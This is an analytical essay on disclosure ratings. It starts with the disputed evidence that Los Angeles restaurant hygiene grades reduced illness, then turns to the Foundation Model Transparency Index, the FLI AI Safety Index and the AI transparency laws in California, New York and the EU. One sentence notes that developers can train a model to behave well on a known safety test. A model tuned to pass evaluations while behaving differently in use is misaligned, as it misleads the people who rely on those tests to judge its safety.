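In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast a three-part series on dirty restaurant kitchens. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), the county passed an ordinance the next month that required restaurants to display a card with their A, B or C grade from health inspectors. The grades took effect in January 1998.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that after hygiene grades were introduced, inspection scores rose, diners became more sensitive to differences in hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. Diners moving to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the improvement in health, so restaurants seemed to have become cleaner too. The grades therefore appeared to work by both the user route and the maintainer route.

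The estimated 20% fall in hospital admissions became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) count nearly 30 places that have adopted restaurant grades since. Somebody cited the illness result in 61% of the policy debates they could find. Fung, Graham and Weil, who developed the "action cycle", had used restaurant grades as their model of good disclosure, based only on the evidence from Los Angeles.

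Jin and Leslie had used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. In 1998, admissions for food-borne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Something else might have changed in Los Angeles that year, such as how readily hospitals admitted people, so they added digestive illnesses that don't come from food, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. The idea was to calculate

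effect = (food-borne change in LA − food-borne change elsewhere) − (other digestive change in LA − other digestive change elsewhere)

The estimated change in the logarithm of admissions was −0.22 where the cards were compulsory and −0.21 where restaurants could choose whether to show them. Both correspond to a fall in admissions of about 20%.

### The outbreak before the grades

This calculation is valid only if, without the grades, food-borne illness in Los Angeles would have followed the same trend as in the rest of California. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data back to 1983 and found that the trends had already differed before the grades. Southern California had just been through one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, and investigators traced much of it to a single egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994, the year before Jin and Leslie's data begin. Northern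 California, which made up much of the comparison group, had no overall increase.

Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and cases fell across the south. Restaurants in Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no grades.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
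| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the year the grades arrived, cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in Orange County.

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying Jin and Leslie's model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. None of those counties had changed its grading policy, so the model should have estimated no effect. Instead, it estimated a fall of about 25% in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, the same as for Los Angeles in their version of the data.

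The placebo test also undermines the comparison between compulsory and voluntary cards. Cards became compulsory in each of the county's 88 cities only when that city adopted the rule, but most large cities did so within a year. The "voluntary" variable therefore mostly stood for 1998 and the "compulsory" one for 1999, and illness was falling in both years. The similar estimates for the two are not evidence that voluntary ratings, such as badges, work as well as mandatory ones.

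### A missing term in the model

Jin and Leslie's regression also did not quite match their description. It included separate trends for food-borne and other digestive illness in Los Angeles but a single shared trend for both in the comparison area. Food-borne admissions were falling and other digestive admissions were rising in both places. Ho and colleagues show the consequences using the rest of Southern California as the comparison area.

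| Change in log admissions after the grades | Los Angeles | Comparison area, actual | Comparison area, shared trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-borne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Other digestive illness | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.05 |

With the actual changes, the effect is (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09), or 0.01, which is close to zero. The shared trend replaces both figures for the comparison area with their average, −0.05, so the effect becomes (−0.19 + 0.05) − (0.08 + 0.05), or −0.27, an apparent 24% fall in food-borne illness. The missing term also made the results look more certain than they were. In simulations, a test that should have raised false alarms 5% of the time raised them 22% of the time over the original period and up to 51% over a longer one.

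With the rest of California as the comparison, correcting the model cut the estimate for compulsory cards from −0.31 to −0.20, which still implies a statistically significant 18% fall. The effect disappeared only when the analysis also accounted for the outbreak, either by comparing Los Angeles with its southern neighbours or by adding campylobacter, the other leading cause of bacterial food poisoning, to the list of illnesses.

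The corrected results don't rule out an effect from the grades. Compared with the rest of Southern California, the estimate for compulsory cards is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.10, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from an 18% fall to a 22% rise. There are too few hospital admissions to tell whether the grades had an effect.

### The reply

In a reply in the same journal, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but agree that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. According to Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Jin and Leslie also accept that results with the missing term are more trustworthy. They argue that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring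 counties too, which would make those counties a bad comparison group.

Some spillover is plausible, because a restaurant chain might clean up its kitchens in every county at once. But Handan-Nader and Ho point out that the region covers over 55,000 square miles, and that San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants, which inspectors visited once or twice a year, so any benefit should have grown gradually and appeared there first. But the supposed effect appeared across the region in the first quarter of 1998, as part of a decline that had begun in 1994.

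Spillover would also undermine the original study, which compared Los Angeles with an area that included those same neighbours. When Handan-Nader and Ho added two earlier years of data, 1993 and 1994, the rest of Southern California was the only comparison area whose earlier trend matched that of Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie agree that media attention, political pressure and food-safety education could each have contributed to changes in Los Angeles. So even a real improvement after January 1998 might have come from the television series rather than the cards.

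### A randomised trial near Seattle

Ho's team came across these problems while planning a trial in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. They had expected to find an effect of about 20%, as in Los Angeles. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, by Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, describes a "stepped-wedge" trial, in which a new policy reaches areas in random order until every area has it. Areas still waiting serve as the comparison group.

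The trial of restaurant hygiene ratings had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in reported illnesses, and it found no appreciable effect. It could have missed a fall of 5% or 10%. The randomisation cost the county little and caused no practical delay, because the county could not have introduced the ratings everywhere at once. A package registry could run a similar trial by adding security scores to the pages of randomly chosen packages first.

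### Inflated and inconsistent grades

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's other two findings. But without the health result, the rise in inspection scores is hard to interpret, because it could come from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. An inspector has a reason to overlook a violation that would turn an A into a B, since the B would hang in the window for months.

Grades elsewhere have had similar problems. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found uniform grade inflation in San Diego, which has graded restaurants since 1947. Diners learn little from a good grade when almost every restaurant has one. If 98 out of 100 restaurants had an A (an invented figure), someone who insisted on an A would avoid only two. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure rules, also mentions some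 evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time.

In New York, Ho found that inspectors differed so much from one another that grades were unreliable, and a restaurant could get a better one because a different inspector came. Ho also found that the grading system distorted how the city used its enforcement resources.

A program like Scorecard avoids both faults because it applies the same rules to every project without leniency, but it cannot use judgement. Self-certified badges are more prone to inflation than restaurant grades because maintainers grade themselves.

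King County tried to make its restaurant inspections more consistent before it published ratings, and the Healthy Food Policy Project's *How an Academic Partnership and Community Engagement Helped Design a Food Safety Rating System* (2020) reports that the inspections improved in quality and consistency. The trial still found no health benefit, so unreliable grades are probably not the only reason restaurant ratings have disappointed.

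*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher scores. A special alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received an alert were less likely to get a second one, so they did respond, at least as measured by inspections. The study did not measure illness.

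### How volunteer maintainers differ

The organisations in the spam experiment had staff whose job included dealing with infected machines, and a restaurant owner can recover the cost of a cleaner kitchen from customers. Many package maintainers have no staff and earn nothing from their packages. Public shaming gives them a reason to improve, but it also gives them a reason to quit, which many have already considered. The spam result therefore applies most directly to packages that companies maintain, and perhaps to companies that build AI.

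Restaurants are also inspected whether or not the results are posted, and a health department can close a dangerous kitchen. The King County trial therefore measured what public ratings add to regular inspections, which may be little because the inspections had already dealt with the worst problems. Nobody inspects most open-source packages, so a rating could improve them more, but no authority steps in if the maintainer ignores it. The spam experiment is more encouraging, because the heaviest spammers responded to publicity from academics who had no power over them.

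Diners see a hygiene grade when they are deciding where to eat, and they can go somewhere else the next day. A developer chooses a package once, may have to rewrite code to replace it, and never chooses its indirect dependencies. The San Francisco scores had more effect when they appeared on a site that customers already used, but a Scorecard result is usually on a page that package users have to look for.

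The experiment could find an effect in six months partly because spam is easy to count. Food-borne illness is harder to count, and even a county as large as Los Angeles averaged only 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year between 1995 and 1999. Doctors and laboratories reported about eight times as many cases, but these also rose and fell with the outbreak.

Attacks on software come in similar bursts. One worm or campaign can account for hundreds of malicious releases in a day, and registries tend to tighten their rules soon afterwards, as npm did after Shai-Hulud. A registry that introduced a public rating at such a time would probably see fewer malicious releases over the following months, even if no maintainer looked at the rating.

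## Scores for AI developers: transparency and safety indexes

Academics and campaigners now publish scores for companies that build AI, much as researchers ranked organisations by their spam. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much a company discloses, and the AI Safety Index grades how responsibly it behaves. Both have had several editions.

### A hundred indicators of openness

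A foundation model is a large AI model on which many products can run, such as the model behind a chatbot. In October 2023, researchers at Stanford and partner universities published the first transparency index for companies that make these models. The main stated aim of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) is to encourage developers to share more information. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, hoped that comparing companies with their competitors would motivate them, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

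The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company's score is the number it meets. About a third concern what goes into the model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Another third concern the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks. The rest concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. A company gets the point for disclosing a fact even if the fact reflects badly on it. Under the original indicators, a developer that disclosed low wages for the people who label its data got the same credit as one that disclosed high wages.

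Two researchers score each indicator separately and settle disagreements by discussion. In the latest edition they agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies met about 41% of the indicators, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about 52% of the time. The researchers then send each company its draft score, and the company can contest it or publish more information.

| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the information | Average | Highest | Lowest |
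|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (joint model), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

No later edition seems to have appeared. The averages rose in 2024 and then fell, but something besides the companies' behaviour also changed with each edition, so the averages alone don't show that AI companies became more open and then less so.

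### Separating real change from changes in method

The first two editions used the same 100 indicators, but in 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) attributes 14.2 points of the 2024 average, about two-thirds of the 21-point rise, to information that companies first made public during the scoring. The remaining seven points probably come from changes in which companies were scored and from facts already public in 2023 that the researchers had missed.

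The 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 happened mostly because the companies in the index changed. Five developers that had averaged about 63 left the index, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

| Companies compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine companies in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
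| The seven that wrote their own report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

Even the smallest of these changes in score comes from comparing answers to different questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced 55 indicators, altered 36 and left nine unchanged. It also made several stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. The new wording alone could account for a two-point fall.

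The average of the seven also hides large gains and losses. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

Specific facts that companies stopped publishing are better evidence of a real decline than the totals are. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta disclosed the type and number of chips it used for Llama 2 but only the type for Llama 4, for which it released no technical report. Wan and colleagues give examples like these but no average for the nine unchanged indicators, which would have been the cleanest measure of change.

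### What companies published during the scoring

The 2024 edition comes closest to measuring an effect. While researchers were scoring them, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, 233 pieces in all. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published the first model card (a document that describes a model and how its makers tested it) for its Jurassic-2 model. Writer disclosed that training its model ran on 1,024 chips for 74 days, used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted about 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. New information accounted for about half of the points scored by AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha.

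The link between the index and these disclosures is strong, because the researchers asked for specific facts by a set date and the companies supplied them in reports written for that purpose. The companies might have published some of the documents anyway, but it is hard to think of another reason for 14 of them to publish so much on the same hundred topics within a few months.

Some of the new information was not useful. Companies disclosed the most about the workers who prepare training data, largely because several stated that they did not use such workers. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. When asked who had created its training data, AI21 Labs replied that most internet users are from industrialised countries, "wealthy, younger, and male". This answer earned no point. Companies also favoured the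 easier indicators within a topic. Twelve of the 14 described their model's risks, but only five had published tests for unintentional harm, and four for deliberate misuse.

Some of the gain has already faded, much as dependencies went stale again after npm maintainers added their first badge. AI21 Labs gave figures for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but withheld them for its 2025 model. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In 2025 companies still clarified, corrected or updated their answers on about 19 indicators each after seeing their draft scores, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. This increase is weaker evidence of an effect than the 2024 figure because it includes corrections of the researchers' oversights.

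A public ranking could also work by making companies prepare for the next one. Bommasani and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that face-recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested the three systems again about a year later, the gaps had shrunk considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as those first found in the other three. Amazon and Kairos serve as a comparison group, though a small one, and the audits measured product quality rather than documentation.

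The same comparison gives little evidence that the transparency index's public scores led companies to disclose more. In 2024 the eight developers with a 2023 score averaged only about one point more than the six newcomers. The newcomers included more developers that release their models openly, and these tend to score higher, so the comparison could hide a small effect of having been scored before. Still, it suggests that companies disclosed more because they were asked to fill in a form, and that an earlier public score mattered much less.

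### Letter grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, has published its AI Safety Index since 2024. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects | Best grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, testing by outsiders | C+ |
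| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published plans for managing severe risks | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for models, voluntary commitments, incident reports, positions on regulation | B+ |

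The Institute's staff gather public evidence on each company and send it a 35-question survey. They pass everything to a panel of seven volunteers, mostly professors of machine learning and specialists in AI governance. Each panellist gives letter grades in the domains they know best, and weights the indicators within a domain as they see fit. The Institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averages the panellists' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score.

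Every domain counts equally, so a company can make up for a weak grade in one with a strong grade in another, as a project can on Scorecard. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing offset its D+ for existential safety. A reader who cares mainly about loss of control over AI would learn more from the existential safety grades, where six of the nine companies failed, than from the overall grade.

### Four editions of grades

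The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index graded six companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, the other five got D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The second edition, in July 2025, covered seven companies, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind (Hardin 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*). The third edition followed in December 2025.

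| Company | 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F | 0.47 |
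| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The grades of the leading companies rose between 2024 and the end of 2025. Over the next seven months, one company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. These grades have not inflated the way restaurant grades did in San Diego.

Small changes in the letter grades mean little. The Institute appears to round down, and a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI lost its C+ by 0.02. Suppose, for illustration, that five panellists graded each domain. One panellist raising one grade by one step would then add about 0.01 to the overall score, so two or three such changes would have kept OpenAI at a C+.

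xAI's fall from D to F is larger, but its causes are mixed. In 2026 the Institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and both count towards current harms, where xAI failed. The company also did not answer the survey. Some of the panel's criticisms do not depend on either change. For example, it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

### Company actions and the safety index

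When the Future of Life Institute launched the first edition of its index, its president, Max Tegmark, said that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody". By 2026 the institute described the index as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The 2026 summary lists recent progress for every company except xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but it doesn't attribute any of that progress to the index. No company seems to have said publicly that it changed a practice because of its grade.

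The survey answers have the strongest link to the index, since they would not exist without it. In 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, and the Institute published their replies in full. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing policies, which companies seldom describe in public. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called five companies' participation in the previous edition a win for transparency. Survey participation is one of the 37 indicators, so companies earn some credit just for replying.

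Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is only weak evidence that the index had an effect. Meta published a more detailed safety framework, which is a company's plan for spotting and handling severe risks. So did several of its competitors, and the Institute notes that they did this as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Google DeepMind's listed progress includes new coverage of harmful manipulation in its framework. Wan and colleagues point out that this matches one of the risks named in the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, which is a more likely source of the change than the index.

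But while the Institute was grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Anthropic kept both its C+ and its first place despite the change, which suggests that a ranking puts little pressure on a company that already leads it.

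### A campaigner as the grader

On its home page, the Future of Life Institute promises to help visitors fight "for a human future" and lists the safety index beside its campaigns, including a Pro-Human AI Declaration. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that disagrees with this policy therefore does worse on that indicator, however good its safety practices are. The panel also includes Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation.

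This lets a company with a bad grade easily respond that its critics set the grading criteria. That response probably carries the most weight with people who are already sceptical of AI risk, who include many of the investors and customers the grades would need to reach. In terms of the action cycle, they may see and understand the grade but not believe it.

The Institute can fairly reply that its staff collect the evidence but don't give the grades, and that the evidence is public, so anyone can reach a different verdict. Academics on the transparency index team also have ties to AI companies. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, and Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished that year's scores.

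The two indexes also largely agree. Eight companies have both a transparency score from December 2025 and a safety grade from July 2026, and the rank correlation between the two is about 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. Anthropic is first on both. The largest disagreement is over DeepSeek, which is fourth of the eight on transparency and seventh on safety. The overall agreement makes it less likely that the Institute's views drive its ranking. It doesn't show that either index measures safety, because both give credit for publishing things, and a large policy department alone could be enough for a company to do well on both.

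Developers' trends on the transparency and safety indexes match less closely than their rankings do. Meta's transparency score dropped from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025, while its safety grade rose from F to D over roughly the same period.

### Published documents and actual practice

A common objection to both indexes is that they grade companies' documents more than their practices. Two of the safety index's six domains, safety frameworks and information sharing, rest mainly on what companies publish. The Institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also cannot always tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. The safety index leaves out some important practices, such as protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose enough to compare.

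The panel can consider evidence beyond the companies' documents when it has any. The text of Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the Institute judged that Meta had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The current-harms domain includes test results for the companies' models, although one panellist called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

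Some other ratings test the models directly, which, like counting outgoing spam, requires no cooperation from the company. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes one from December 2026 that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Models differed widely in the comparison, and those that anyone can download did worst. But developers can train a model to behave well on a known test.

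Most of the remaining ratings assess documents. SaferAI, a nonprofit, scores companies' safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, tracked what companies do to avert catastrophic risks, but its last update was in September 2025. The Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research as part of its own evidence, so these ratings are not independent checks on its grades.

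### Disagreement within the panel

Experts can differ sharply over how dangerous advanced AI is and what a good plan would look like, and the Institute lets each panellist weigh the indicators differently. It acknowledges that this freedom is in tension with consistent grading. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C means that all seven panellists thought a company mediocre or that they were split between As and Fs.

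Averaging protects a company from one unusually harsh panellist, the panel grades every company on the same scales, and six of the seven panellists had also graded the previous edition. Confidentiality may help them be frank. But the Institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without saying who gave them, so readers would know how much a difference between a C and a C+ means.

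Military use is one indicator on which reasonable graders would disagree. Anthropic gave up a contract with the US Defense Department because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, but the panel still criticised it for "questionable military engagements". A buyer with different politics might want that indicator left out or scored in the opposite direction.

### Companies that decline to answer

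Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the Institute's 2026 survey and averaged 0.58, while the five companies that answered averaged 1.83. The transparency index had a similar gap in 2025, when companies that wrote their own report averaged 54 and the others averaged 25.

Some of the gap is probably a selection effect, with secretive companies both refusing to answer and disclosing less in general. Wan and colleagues tested this on six indicators that depend on something public, such as whether the company has released a change log. Writing a report doesn't raise a company's score on these indicators. Companies that wrote one met 4.6 of the six on average, and the others met 3.5. Companies that didn't write a report do seem to disclose less in general, but this difference is much smaller than the gap in total scores, so a good part of that gap must come from writing the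 report.

A low score could therefore mean only that a company was unwilling to fill in a form. The graders reply that a refusal is informative, and that leaving out companies that refuse would reward them. The Institute grades every company it selects, whether it answers or not. The Stanford team is less consistent. It compiled its own reports on six companies it considered too important to omit. One of them, Anthropic, scored 46, the highest of the six. Microsoft, which had a score in 2024, declined to take part in 2025 and received no score.

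Nine of the other companies the Stanford team contacted in 2025 also received no score. Of the companies that declined, one did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency was not suited to a firm that sells to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. Many volunteer maintainers also cite a lack of time when discussing Scorecard, but that reason is harder to accept from a company that can afford to train a foundation model.

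### Whether companies keep their published commitments

A grade for a published safety plan means little if the company does not follow the plan, and outsiders can seldom check whether it does. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated them for SaferAI against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not just due to an impossible standard. Many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

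The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, found few outside checks of whether companies comply with their own frameworks. The reasons it gives are that most frameworks are new, public information is scarce and standard audits are lacking.

Researchers know more about an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House secured from 15 companies in two rounds in 2023. The commitments covered safety testing before release, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had followed through, and the international review describes the results as uneven. Companies did worst on protecting models from theft. By the end of 2024, when there were 16 signatories, 11 had published nothing about it. Some of them may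 have had good security without disclosing it, so the study measures visible compliance, which could be higher or lower than actual compliance.

The transparency index may have made a difference here. Wan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition now disclose how they protect their models, and say this is because some of them released the information during the scoring. They saw this firsthand, but they also run the index. The two studies also covered different lists of companies and may not have demanded the same level of detail.

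Grading companies on their promises is also difficult because, as the pause pledges show, a company can avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it first. If raters only checked whether companies kept their current promises, a company that had promised nothing would have a perfect record. The Institute therefore compares each framework with its predecessors. For instance, it urged Anthropic to reverse the changes that the third version of its framework had made to its pause commitments.

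### Customers, investors and staff

The only evidence that anyone outside the companies uses these scores concerns customers, and it is thin. In 2024 some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they had taken part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and IBM advertises the trustworthiness of its models. A company that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of its legal and practical risks, so it has more reason to ask about training data than someone who chats with the model at home.

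However, Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39. IBM may have had less to lose by disclosing, because the model it submitted cost about $10 million to build, and the recipe for a model that size is a much less valuable secret than the recipe for a leading one. IBM also copied the format of the researchers' sample answers almost throughout. A transparency index is meant to produce complete and well-organised answers, though the same copying would look like box-ticking if it concerned a safety practice.

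The leading American developers Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored in the middle of the 2025 transparency index, from 31 to 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see no advantage in a high one. If that is right, a ranking can pull the worst performers up towards the average, as it did with spam, but will do little more. xAI doesn't fit this pattern, since it tied for the lowest transparency score and received a failing safety grade.

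The press has covered the safety grades widely. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported the December grades for the business magazine Fortune. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned corporate buyers that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. This is sound advice, but buyers who follow it will need another source for their purchasing decisions.

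No published study seems to have tested whether a grade changes which AI company customers choose, how investors value the company, or where engineers decide to work. Bommasani and colleagues expected their index to help employees who want to push for openness from inside. That is plausible but hard to observe from outside, though interviews might reveal it. They describe a study by Lauren Kogen of a ranking of 26 large technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression, for which representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups gave interviews. Kogen concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced the companies. Nobody seems to have done a similar interview study of either AI index.

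## Laws that make AI developers publish safety information

A company that ignores an index risks only a bad grade. California, New York and the European Union have now passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose some safety information.

A law can require AI developers to publish a safety document, follow it, and have an outsider check that they do. A duty to publish is easy to enforce because anyone can see when a document is missing. Outsiders find it much harder to tell whether a company does what its document describes. The US government's self-attestation form for software suppliers had this weakness because nobody routinely checked the suppliers' promises.

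### Three laws and their start dates

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the legal text in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

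New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

The EU AI Act covers far more than safety disclosure. Part of it applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of these models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission only gained the power to enforce them through investigations and fines on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

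| Law | In force | Largest penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | In force for 11 months |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No company has had to comply yet |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable for four months, with no fine announced |

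Large companies risk much larger fines in the EU than in California. The EU could fine a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. California would need to prove hundreds of separate violations to reach a similar sum.

### What goes to the public and what goes to officials

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework on their websites. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law addresses catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

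The company must also publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why.

Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Any developer the law covers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

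New York will require much the same from January. Large developers must, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk, "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework. They must also file disclosures and report incidents within 72 hours. California's legislators dropped a plan to let the attorney general write rules on the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York, by contrast, gave its Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the state could later specify how detailed a framework must be.

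The EU requires developers to publish less. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, adopt a copyright policy, and document certain information for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission of them, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks.

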